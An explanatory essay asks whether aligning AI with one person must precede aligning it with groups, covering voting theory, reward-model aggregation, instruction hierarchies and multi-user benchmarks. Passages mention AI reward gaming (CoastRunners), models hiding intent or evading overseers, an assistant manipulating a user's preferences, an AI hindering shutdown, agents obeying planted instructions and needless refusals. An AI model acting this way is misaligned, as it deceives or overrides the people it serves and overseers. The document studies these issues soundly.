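Suppose an assistant decides what percentage of a 100-person firm's canteen budget goes on vegetarian food, and its target is the average of the percentages the employees would choose. It guesses each person's choice from old lunch receipts and is typically off by 10 points, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the average of the 100 guesses is typically off by about 10 / √100 = 1 point. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the assistant will land within three points of the average more than 99 times in 100, but within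 three points of a given employee's choice only about one time in four.

This assistant can serve the group to a standard that it can't meet for any single member, which refutes the person claim. Both the assistant and the two-key safe refute a weaker version of the claim, that a system that serves a group must be able to serve at least one person alone.

The arithmetic comes from research on the wisdom of crowds. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) takes it as uncontroversial that a group's combined judgment beats its members' individual judgments, on average, when those are largely unbiased and independent. It credits this condition to Francis Galton in 1907. The benefit shrinks when people influence each other. *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2020) explains that individual biases cancel only while they are uncorrelated, and people who share information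 can make the same mistakes.

In that research many people judge one fact, such as the future price of a share, whereas in the canteen one system judges many people, so its errors are less likely to be independent. If the assistant assumes that everyone who buys soup is a vegetarian, it repeats the same mistake in many of its guesses. If every guess is 10 points too high, the average is also 10 points too high, and adding employees will not reduce the error. The assistant is then no better at serving the group than at serving one person.

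The average may also be a poor target. If half the staff want 20% and half want 80%, an assistant that spends exactly 50% meets its target but gives nobody what they asked for. This is a reason to choose another target, but it doesn't show that alignment with one person must come first, because the assistant's problem wasn't a failure to serve one employee alone.

### Groups of one

A statement close to the person claim is true, namely that a method that works for a group of any size also works for a group of one. A majority vote with one voter gives that voter's choice. The sum of one person's welfare is that person's welfare, and a safe that needs every owner's key is an ordinary safe when it has one owner. A fully general solution to the problem of many people therefore includes a solution for Ana. This relation is *containment*.

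Containment doesn't hold for a method that works only for some group sizes. A team of three might agree that whenever two of them disagree, the third decides. This rule settles many of their disputes, but it doesn't help an assistant serve Ana, because one person has no such disputes to settle. The canteen assistant's method works for a hundred people and gets steadily worse as the group shrinks to one.

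Some rules for group decisions give a result for every group size but still fail a group of one. For example, a club might keep its present arrangements unless at least two members vote for a change. With only one member, it would never change anything, whatever that member wanted. Voting theorists therefore list working properly with one voter as a separate requirement. It goes back to a 1974 paper by H. P. Young on the Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out Young's axioms, including *faithfulness*, which requires the group's ranking to match the voter's when there is only one voter. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) includes a version of faithfulness among the requirements that any reasonable voting rule should arguably meet.

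Containment supports the priority claim less than it may seem to. It means that a completely general solution must also solve Ana's case, but it doesn't show which of the two solutions people will find first. A team of three also doesn't need a completely general solution.

Nor does solving alignment with one person solve alignment with several. When Ana's assistant is unsure what she wants, it can ask her, and her answer settles the matter. When the team's assistant asks, it may get three different answers. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that belong to different people or organisations, gives this as one of the ways in which having several principals is a different kind of problem, since there is no single principal who can resolve any conflict "by fiat".

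### Why individual alignments do not add up

Suppose engineers solved the one-person problem for each member of the team, so that separate models of Ben, Chloe and Dev perfectly predicted what each person wants. We might then hope that an assistant could serve the team by doing whatever the models predict all three people would approve.

Travis LaCroix argues against this hope in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He writes that the intersection of principals' preferences "rapidly diminishes" as their number grows. If there are 1,000 ways to run an office and each person independently finds half of them acceptable, Ben accepts 500, Ben and Chloe both accept about 250, and all three accept about 125. With ten people, about one is left. Real colleagues agree more than this, so the overlap would shrink more slowly, but adding a person can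 never enlarge it. LaCroix thinks the set of preferences that all humans share is effectively empty.

If LaCroix is right, aligning an assistant with a group can't mean aligning it with each member separately and having it do only what all of them accept. His argument doesn't rule out other ways of combining people's preferences. A vote or a welfare sum can produce a decision even when no option is acceptable to everybody. LaCroix also describes methods that preserve disagreement, such as "jury learning", which models several evaluators and keeps their judgments separate instead of averaging them. He complains that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is designed mainly to match average preferences, and that this smooths over legitimate differences.

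The overlap may also be larger than he suggests if people look for what everybody rejects, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with extinction. Critch and Krueger propose that when many people have a stake, they may agree more easily on what counts as misalignment than on what counts as alignment. But a list of forbidden outcomes, like the team's vetoes, doesn't give an assistant a task.

LaCroix's argument shows that individual alignments are not sufficient for group alignment, whereas the priority claim is that single-principal alignment is necessary. A defender can therefore accept everything LaCroix writes about shrinking overlap and still hold the priority claim. The safe and the canteen are a bigger problem for it, because in both cases a group gets what it needs from a system that cannot serve its members one by one.

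LaCroix's broader theory also bears on whether alignment with one person must come before alignment with many. He holds that misalignment can arise in three separate ways: the system has the wrong objective, people cannot see or check what it is doing, or it serves some principals at the expense of others. Progress on one problem doesn't guarantee progress on another, and may set it back. For example, adding principals can make the objective harder to define. He also proposes a "scaling hypothesis", that alignment becomes harder as systems grow more general, spread more widely and affect more diverse people. He presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem.

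His example from the easy end of the scale is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He attributes part of its success to a narrow target, which is easy to formalise and limits the number of people with a direct stake. But the number of people may matter less than he implies. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold without making conflicting demands on it, because they agree on what a correct prediction is. Aligning an AI with just two people can be harder than this if they want different things, as a married couple might when choosing a thermostat setting.

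LaCroix also responds to philosophers such as Gabriel and Keeling, who would settle the matter with a fair procedure. He argues that people who agree on a procedure may stop fighting over who decides, but the system may still have a poor objective and its users may still be unable to check it. He also doubts that real institutions can make a procedure completely fair, because some people will always have more power, expertise and information than others. His point about objectives amounts to the target claim, because someone still has to build a system that reliably carries out the result of a fair vote.

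Some requirements appear only when there is a group. Critch and Krueger want a committee that oversees a powerful AI system to be able to discuss it in private. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose shutting it down if the system could learn of a failed proposal and make a later shutdown harder. They admit that this is in tension with their suggestion that the system should model the committee's discussions to serve it well. Perfect models of Ben, Chloe and Dev would not resolve that tension, and might make it worse.

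### Whether one person is one target

The discussion so far has treated Ana as a single, clear target, in contrast to the team. She may not be one, if Kanwal and Tran are right that a person's preferences are neither single nor fixed. Suppose she is choosing a flat and cares equally about price, quiet and distance from work. Flat A is the cheapest, followed by B and then C. B is the quietest, then C, then A. C is the nearest, then A, then B. If she prefers whichever flat wins on two of the three counts, she prefers A to B (price and distance), B to C (price and quiet) and C to A (quiet and distance). Her preferences run in a circle, as the team's did over the budget.

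May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations no utility theory can reflect people's actual preferences, even approximately. Utilities are numbers, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Scores therefore can't represent circular preferences, and an assistant that stores Ana's wishes as a score for each flat will misrepresent her, however much data it collects.

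*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes the comparison with a group further. It describes a person's preferences as built up from many patterns of social approval and disapproval, which may belong to different identities. Ana, choosing a holiday, might be drawn both to what her family approves of and to what her colleagues admire. Combining these influences is like combining votes, except that it happens "inside one individual", so Arrow's theorem applies there too. According to the paper, the resulting limits help explain familiar quirks of human choice, including the effect of a question's wording.

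People also change their minds. Suppose Ana tells her assistant late one evening to send a resignation letter, and by breakfast she hopes it hasn't gone. If the designers made her latest instruction binding, the letter went out that night. They could instead have made the assistant hold such letters until she confirms them the next day. This would work like the two-key safe, with Ana's agreement needed once in the evening and again in the morning.

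One person is still an easier principal than three, for at least two reasons. If the assistant asks Ana which of her wishes should win, she has the authority to decide, but none of the three colleagues has that authority over the others. And when one of Ana's wishes loses to another, she both bears the loss and gets the benefit, so questions of fairness mostly don't arise, whereas Ben could fairly complain if Chloe got her way at his expense.

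Deferring to Ana still requires the assistant to know when to ask her and which of her answers to trust. What she says at night may conflict with what she says at breakfast, and both carry her authority. "Do what Ana wants" is therefore underspecified, as is "do what the team wants." Designers who start with the one-person case still have to choose a rule for combining that person's conflicting wishes.

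## The engineering reading: must the techniques be developed in that order?

A rule for combining people's wishes is useless until engineers can make a machine follow it. The engineering reading concerns the order in which they develop techniques for doing so, and it has a strict and a weak version. On the strict version, nobody can develop techniques for several principals until somebody has developed techniques for one. On the weak version, people could work in any order, but techniques for several principals are easier to develop, or more likely to succeed, once techniques for one exist.

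### What would refute each version

A single counterexample would refute the strict version, but what counts as a counterexample depends on what "developed" means. If it means that researchers have solved the one-person problem, the strict version is already false, because nobody has solved that problem and Desai, Critch and Russell still built a simple agent for owners with different beliefs. If it means only that somebody had already written software for one user, no counterexample is possible, because people did that decades ago. The version worth testing is the intermediate claim that every technique for several principals builds on some earlier technique for making a system serve one.

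Critch and Krueger describe a counterexample to this as well, although they don't present it as one. They suggest requiring an AI system to behave as if it had never learned of a committee's private discussion about it, even if that discussion leaks. They point out that this closely resembles a requirement from research on discrimination, such as that a bank's software must not let an applicant's race affect its decisions, and they propose to build on that research. The people who did that research were concerned with how institutions treat different groups, and they didn't need a technique for making software loyal to one user.

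A defender can answer that ignoring leaked secrets is a small part of serving a committee, and that the strict version may still hold for complete assistants. The defender then has to explain why engineers could not train an assistant on a team's majority decisions from the first day. Such training may be hard, but the strict version implies that it is impossible, and no argument for the order supports that. The weak version is much more plausible.

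The weak version can be true even if starting with one person costs more overall. Suppose a lab would pay $12 million to develop techniques for teams from scratch, but only $4 million if it already had techniques for one person. The weak version is true of this lab. But if the one-person techniques cost $10 million, the lab pays $14 million by starting with Ana and $12 million by going straight to the team. If the team techniques also work for a group of one, the second route gives it Ana's assistant at no extra cost.

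Researchers could measure part of this by training two copies of the same model, one on 5,000 ratings from individuals followed by 5,000 from teams, and the other on 10,000 ratings from teams. If the first copy handled new team disputes better, that would support the weak version, at least for that kind of model and that amount of data.

### The case for starting with one person

Many AI failures do not depend on how many people the system serves. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A team's assistant that earns a reward whenever a majority approves its plan could game that reward too, perhaps by calling the vote while a likely opponent is away.

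A system may also learn to deceive the people who oversee it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe the worry that training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable may leave its bad behaviour intact and teach it to hide its intent. A system can also *misgeneralise*, or learn a rule that fits its training but fails in new situations. Ana's assistant might learn to obey anyone who writes from her address. If Chloe voted with the majority in every training example, the team's assistant might learn to obey Chloe.

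Fixing any of these failures would probably help both Ana and the team. That is a good reason to work on the failures, but a weaker reason to work on them with one principal. Researchers can study some failures in systems that barely have a principal, such as the boat, whose makers only wanted it to finish a race. And the mistake about Chloe would never have come up in work with Ana alone.

A better argument for starting with one person is that failures are easier to trace. If Ana's assistant sends out a budget with the salaries in it, engineers can ask her whether she wanted that, and if she didn't, the assistant is at fault. If the team's assistant does the same, it may have misread Dev's wishes, miscounted the votes, or correctly carried out a vote that Dev lost. The engineers have to rule out more explanations before they can repair anything.

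How much this matters depends on the target. When a team votes, engineers can check the result against the ballots, which are a clearer record than Ana's memory of what she meant. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague also warns against treating one person as a clear standard, since a person's wishes can conflict. An AI system aligned with such a person might find it useful to make them more consistent. For example, an assistant could gradually talk Ana out of wanting long holidays, because she would be easier to serve if she only wanted to work. The group thinks this pressure could be dangerous and that too few people study it. If the group is right, research on alignment with one person needs some of the techniques that the priority claim puts later.

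### How discoveries might flow

Critch and Krueger expect research on one person and one system to "naturally flow through" to a better understanding of cases with several people or several systems, which should in turn help with cases that have several of both. They also order the research by what people need to be able to do. Understanding a system helps people instruct it, and both help people control it. They write that the earlier work will "benefit but not subsume" the later work, so people will still need to do research on instruction after research on understanding has succeeded.

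Combining the two orderings gives a *lattice*, in which some pairs of items are ordered and others are not. Each item is a combination, such as understanding for one person and one system, and progress on it should help every item that is at least as far along in both orderings. A tool that shows Ana why her assistant archived a message should help Ben, Chloe and Dev understand theirs, and later help them instruct it. Ana's three separate assistants and the team's shared one are not ordered relative to each other, so research on either can go ahead without the other.

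Techniques developed for one user seem to extend to many most readily when the aim is to help people understand a system. Critch and Krueger think these methods will extend easily to several users, and they name only one exception, the committee's privacy. For instruction, they list three problems that need separate work: modelling how a committee deliberates, moderating its disagreements about facts, and finding plans that people can accept even though they still disagree.

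For disagreements about facts, the starting point is a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs, and each one's current opinion is common knowledge between them, their opinions must be the same. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people could agree to within a margin ε by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information, or about 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. Real committees don't reason perfectly, so this is only a beginning, but these results don't draw on research into serving one person.

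The lattice is a forecast, and Critch and Krueger don't measure how much any discovery has helped with a later problem. They place 12 of their 29 research directions in the category for one person and one system, partly because they put a direction that helps in several categories under the earliest one. They also distinguish the benefits of researching a technique from those of releasing it, since a one-person technique can help later researchers even if releasing it early does harm.

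Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that making an AI safe for its developers is by far the most urgent problem, but one of his remarks counts against the idea that techniques for alignment with one person carry over to alignment with many. The Prague group uses "interface" to mean any point where two systems with different goals meet, such as a developer and its AI, or a government and an AI company. The group complains that researchers usually study one interface and assume that the others are at most loosely connected to it. Yudkowsky replied that the interface between developers and one AI is vastly harder and deadlier than the rest, and that the skills for dealing with governments are "mostly unrelated on a technical level" to it.

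If the skills are unrelated, solving the developers' problem will not make the other problems easier to solve. Danger may still be a reason to work on that problem first, but that reason belongs to the strategic reading. Yudkowsky was also talking about politics, not about making one assistant serve three colleagues. The group replied that AI progress will probably be gradual, so AI systems will change politics well before any is powerful enough to take over. In that case the technical and political problems would be hard to separate.

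### Loading the values later

The weak version assumes that what engineers build for Ana can be given a different target later. Gabriel questions a general form of this assumption, the simple thesis that researchers could "load" any system of values afterwards.

His doubt comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical reward. Maximising a total resembles act utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. It fits less well with theories that require only that people have enough of certain goods, or that give people rights no benefit to others can override.

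To make the assistant respect Dev's veto on sharing salaries, an engineer might subtract 10 points from its reward whenever it shares them. The assistant would then keep the salaries private if sharing them would please a client and earn 6 points, but share them if that would win a contract worth 15 points, for a net gain of 5. The engineer meant to forbid sharing, but the penalty only discourages it. If the engineer raises the penalty to a million points, a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a salary by accident lowers the expected reward by 100 points, so the assistant may stop sending documents altogether. Gabriel notes that the most promising alternative, which builds constraints into the training, requires designers to specify them fully in advance and tends to respect them only approximately.

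A target that adds up everybody's welfare avoids this difficulty, because it is supposed to trade one person's loss against another's gain. A technique for maximising Ana's satisfaction might therefore extend easily to a team that adds up its members' welfare but badly to a team that relies on vetoes.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* found a similar trade-off in agents that act for one person while other people press them for information. The researchers tried better prompts and trained small models to imitate a well-prompted one. Like reinforcement learning with a single reward, these methods only exchanged leaks for needless refusals. This suggests that current methods do not easily handle even the presence of other people. But the tests did not include matching conversations without other people, so some of the refusals may have had other causes.

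Gabriel thinks the methods may limit which values engineers can encode, but he still regards openness to many values as a good design aim, provided that engineers deliberately work towards it. His objection also applies to one person. Ana may want her medical records kept private no matter what, and an engineer who could guarantee her that would have much of what is needed to implement Dev's veto. So one-person research will probably transfer better if it deals early on with strict prohibitions as well as with learning to please.

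### Designs that assume one user

One-person work can also build assumptions into a design without anyone choosing them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found one in the conversation format developers use to train chatbots. The format usually labels each message as coming from the system's operator, the user or the assistant. It has only one label for the user, so if Ben, Chloe and Dev share a chatbot, the software typically merges their messages into one user message with their names in the text. The model has no separate way of representing who is speaking or what each person may see.

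The reward contains another assumption, because training on human ratings typically reduces people's preferences to one number. In the earlier welfare example, sending the full budget raised the team's total by 1 unit, although Chloe lost 4. If the developers store only the total, this decision looks the same as one that pleased all three slightly. If the team later adopts a rule that nobody may lose more than 3 units, the developers can't apply it to their old data without collecting the ratings again, because they no longer know what Chloe lost. Keeping a separate number for each person from the start would have taken almost no extra work.

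Yang and colleagues conclude that moving from one principal to several is "not a superficial generalization", but their formula gives the weak version some support. The assistant chooses the action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. With one user, the sum has only one term, the utility that researchers on one-person alignment try to learn, and questions of weight and precedence disappear. So research on Ana could help engineers learn each user's utility, which is an important part of the problem, but it gives them no practice with the weights or the precedence rules.

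Engineers can sometimes add what is missing to a finished system. Critch and Krueger cite a method by Hardt and colleagues that adjusts a trained predictor to remove a precisely defined form of discrimination. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes how to steer a language model towards several objectives as it produces its answer, without retraining it. The method treats each objective as a principal that offers the model incentives, taking into account the other principals' offers. If the incentives are too weak, the model keeps its original behaviour.

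These methods show that not every single-user assumption is hard to undo. But the "principals" in the second method are objectives, and a user sets the importance of each. Ben, Chloe and Dev would have to agree on those settings before using it, and the method doesn't help them do that.

### A different structure

In discussing his post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) with readers, Critch argued that aligning AI with society takes more than a new objective, because the AI must fit in as well as serve. To fit in, it must be structured so that other people can see how it works, that it does good and that it is fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours.

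Ana may be content with an assistant that never explains itself, as long as she likes the results. Chloe, who has just lost a vote, has more reason to check that the assistant counted the votes properly. If engineers have spent years improving an assistant whose reasoning nobody can follow, they may not be able to add accurate explanations of how it decides later.

One reply is that a sufficiently capable and well-aligned assistant would realise that its users need other people to trust it, and would change its own structure. Critch accepts that this might happen but would rather build systems that fit into society from the start. A better reply is that transparency is the first item on his and Krueger's list of research for one person and one system, so one-person work may well produce part of the structure. It is less likely to produce visible fairness, because Ana's assistant has no other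 principal to treat unfairly.

Jha and colleagues argue more generally that work on one kind of alignment can set back another. They distinguish three ideals. *Task reliability* means that a system does what its developers or users want. *Social judiciousness* means that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. *Takeover avoidance* means that it does not pursue goals that would lead it to escape human control. For example, reducing a chatbot's false statements helps limit misinformation. But researchers who fear a takeover may object if this also makes the system more competent and more aware of its situation, because a system with hidden aims could use that awareness to evade its overseers.

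None of the three ideals is defined by the number of principals. The example closest to the priority claim is a recommendation system that reliably serves the company by maximising clicks, as its developers intended, but harms the public by encouraging addiction or polarisation. This would count against the weak version if building such a system also made it harder to build a better one later, but the example does not show that.

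Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some techniques can serve more than one ideal. For example, filtering training data may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of task reliability. But they have found no published argument that the ideals broadly agree. They also haven't measured how often the ideals conflict, and they propose this as a subject for research. Their paper therefore gives a reason to check whether work on one-person alignment makes later work harder.

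### What happened to operating systems

The history of operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs, shows what can happen when designers start with one user. Microsoft's MS-DOS, which appeared in 1981, gave whoever sat at the keyboard control of everything on the machine. It had no accounts or passwords, and any program could change any file. Protection between users had already been invented, and researchers at MIT had demonstrated a system that many people could use at once twenty years earlier. But the processor in the first IBM personal computers could not stop one program from overwriting another's memory, and a simple system for one person suited the machine.

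Microsoft later tried adding support for multiple users to its existing system. Windows 95 could keep separate settings for each user and ask for a password at startup, but anyone could usually skip the password by pressing Cancel, and files still had no owners. For real protection, Microsoft wrote a new core, Windows NT, which it released in 1993 with user accounts and permissions for individual files. Apple added support for multiple users to its old Macintosh system in 1999, and two years later replaced that system with one built on Unix, which had long supported many users.

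Microsoft moved its home customers to the new core with Windows XP in 2001, but many other companies' programs were still written on the old assumption. They saved their settings in folders shared by the whole machine and failed if the user lacked administrator powers. So most people at home kept using administrator accounts, which gave any harmful program they ran the same powers. Windows Vista, which reached home users in 2007, silently redirected settings meant for the shared folders to private copies for each user.

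This history gives the weak version partial support. Microsoft could reuse the look of Windows and many of its programs, and money from the single-user system helped pay for the new one. But it could not reuse the old core for protection, and it spent years working around habits that programmers had learned when there was only one user. Techniques have also moved from multi-user systems to single-user ones. Google's Android gives each app on a phone its own user account, a mechanism meant to separate people, so that one app cannot read another's data. This protects the phone's owner even if nobody else ever uses the phone.

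The comparison with AI is limited because operating systems mostly keep people apart. Giving Ben and Chloe private folders wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether to send the budget. When computer users do conflict, an administrator usually has the final say, whereas the three colleagues have equal standing. So even an operating system that protected its users perfectly would leave most of the team's problem unsolved.

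The difficulty of changing course may differ too. Businesses expected their old programs to run for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models often, so a bad assumption in a model might not last as long. But Microsoft's engineers could read the code that let any program write to any folder, while nobody can point to the part of a trained model that contains the assumption of a single user. Retraining might remove that assumption easily, but engineers would find it harder to check that it was gone.

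## The order in which AI systems have actually been built

If techniques for serving many people build on techniques for serving one, AI companies should have learned to serve a single user first, then used what they learned to serve groups. The historical record partly fits this prediction. But the training method behind most chatbots relied on many people's judgments from early on, although those people were judging how well a system served one user at a time.

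### Forty raters and one reward

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did what users asked much more often.

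To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked between four and nine of its answers to the same request. A second model, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 1 means they will prefer it about 73% of the time. InstructGPT then learned by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

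The contractors often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Those who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who supplied none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues thought these rates quite high for such a complex task, and noted that researchers who judged summaries in an earlier project agreed about 73% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences of opinion, because the researchers sent most comparisons to only one contractor to save money.

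The reward model was also nearly as accurate for raters whose judgments it had not learned from. The researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four and had it predict the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters in its training data. So people probably have a lot in common when they judge answers to ordinary requests, which is weak evidence against LaCroix's picture of preferences that hardly overlap.

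The contractors were not principals, though, because they didn't rate the answers by what they wanted for themselves. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to work out what the person who wrote the request had intended, and to skip the request if they couldn't tell. InstructGPT therefore learned from many people how to follow one person's intentions at a time.

The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" names several groups. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the rating instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they had written many of the requests in the data. A customer might want a product that keeps people online for as long as possible, which those people may not want. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting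 list that had started with its own employees.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once. They thought a company may want to give a minority's ratings more weight when a text affects that minority. They also suggested building models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but warned that such models might still affect people outside the group. The researchers who made one-user training work had therefore noticed the problem of several principals, but left it for later.

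### What a single reward does with disagreement

A reward model has to combine the raters' judgments, even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the usual method combines them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Their proof covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

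Suppose 100 raters, 60 from wealthier families and 40 from poorer ones, rank three answers to a student who asks how to pay for college. One answer covers only scholarships for good grades, one covers only the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, and one covers both. An answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Answer | The 60 wealthier raters | The 40 poorer raters | Borda points | Comparisons it wins |
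|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships only | First | Third | 60 × 2 = 120 | 60% |
| Both | Second | First | 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 | 70% |
| Pell Grant only | Third | Second | 40 × 1 = 40 | 20% |

The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. The answer that covers both the scholarship and the grant wins 40% of its comparisons with the scholarship answer and all of its comparisons with the grant answer, an average of 70%. It therefore gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 raters thought the scholarship answer was best.

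If the researchers leave out the answer that covers only the Pell Grant, the scholarship answer wins 60 to 40 against the one that covers both, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. Poorer students therefore hear about the grant only when the comparisons include an answer that no rater put first. This breaks one of Arrow's conditions, that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two.

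The wealthier raters could get the same result by lying. If all 60 claim that the answer covering both is the worst, it wins only 40% of its comparisons, the grant answer wins 50%, and the scholarship answer comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. Their theorem also applies to Ben, Chloe and Dev, whose rankings of the three budget options ran in a circle. Each option has the same Borda count, so a reward model would score all three equally, as if none of the colleagues cared which was chosen.

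The method also ignores how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot that gives advice on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly wealthy customers. The wealthy students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, but the poorer ones need to know about it. Suppose that mentioning it lowers the welfare of each of 80 wealthy students by 1 unit and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by 10 units. Mentioning the grant then raises total welfare by 200 − 80 = 120 units, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by total welfare from such comparisons, however many it has, because a rater with a mild preference makes the same choice as a rater with a strong one.

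The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions, but in a small simulation the learned scores came close to the Borda count. Under some conditions, the reward also ranks answers by their average benefit, roughly when people's opinions are spread in the same way for every answer. Pooling may do little harm for many everyday requests.

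Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a fix, a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested the model on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts that try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Using the low end of the new model's range as the score reduced that figure to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This suggests that engineers can preserve some information about disagreement without collecting new data. But a wide range doesn't show who disagrees, so it would not help an assistant respect Dev's veto.

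So pooled training came early, but it did not produce a system that serves several identifiable people. If Ben and Chloe had been among OpenAI's contractors, InstructGPT would have been trained on data from both, but it would have treated every user as the same anonymous person.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker et al., 2022) describes a system trained on the preferences of identifiable people. Participants wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and a language model wrote statements that the group might agree on. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each participant would like each statement, and combined the predictions with an explicit aggregation rule. People preferred the resulting statements to those of a model without this training more than 70% of the time.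 The system used the same kind of preference learning as InstructGPT, which fits the claim that techniques for many build on techniques for one. The work also shows that the one-person problem did not have to be solved first, at least for the narrow task of writing a statement.

### Principals in ranks

Companies that sell chatbots soon had to settle conflicts between a product's developer and its users. A bank may tell its chatbot to discuss only banking, and a customer may ask it for a poem. OpenAI handles such conflicts with a ranking set out in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when they conflict. A user can override the default rule against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but no user can override the rule against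 helping to build a bomb. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also ranks principals, with Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users. The order is not strict, since an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Operators can also give different users authority over different matters.

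To make a model respect a ranking, developers train it to give more weight to text identified as trusted by special markers or its position. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls this method an instruction hierarchy and reports that models still do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. In a test it cites, Zhan and colleagues planted instructions in material that AI agents read while working. An agent based on GPT-4, an older model, followed them in about a quarter of cases.

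One-person techniques extend easily to people who are ranked, because no one's wishes have to be combined. The model finds the highest-ranked person whose instruction applies and serves that person much as it would serve Ana. This is some evidence for the weak version of the engineering reading in cases where principals have different ranks, which Ben, Chloe and Dev do not.

When two instructions have the same rank, the Model Spec favours explicit instructions over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version. Preferring the later instruction makes sense for one person, whose latest request is usually the one she still wants. But if Ben and Chloe share a user account, and Ben tells the assistant at 9:00 to send the budget and Chloe tells it at 9:05 to hold it, the rule favours Chloe, and Ben can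 win by repeating himself at 9:06. OpenAI has revised the document several times since. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes for the 18 August update on teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, along with smaller edits, but none about groups of users.

### Testing models with several users

Yang and colleagues, who criticised the chat format that has only one label for the user, also built Muses-Bench, a set of tests covering three office situations. They ran it on 26 models, from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began to release in July 2026.

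In the first situation, several users give instructions at once. For example, a chief executive wants the company to stop developing a new model, and an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Each user has a level of authority, and the model must choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. In the second, the model guards a protected resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. People not on the list also ask for the data, sometimes faking permission, claiming urgency or playing a role. In the third, the model has to schedule a meeting. In half of these cases it gets everyone's availability at the start, and in the other half it has to ask for what is missing.

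Yang and colleagues use a measure called F1 to score how well a model chooses which instructions to accept. F1 is twice the number of instructions the model rightly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. A model that should accept five instructions and accepts four, three of them rightly, scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67, or 67 on their scale. Only a model that accepts every valid instruction and no others scores 100. They also check whether the model obeys simple requirements in the instructions, such as keeping a report under 100 words. For the protected data, one score measures how well the model keeps secrets from people without permission, and another measures how often people with permission get what they ask for.

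| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Meetings scheduled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
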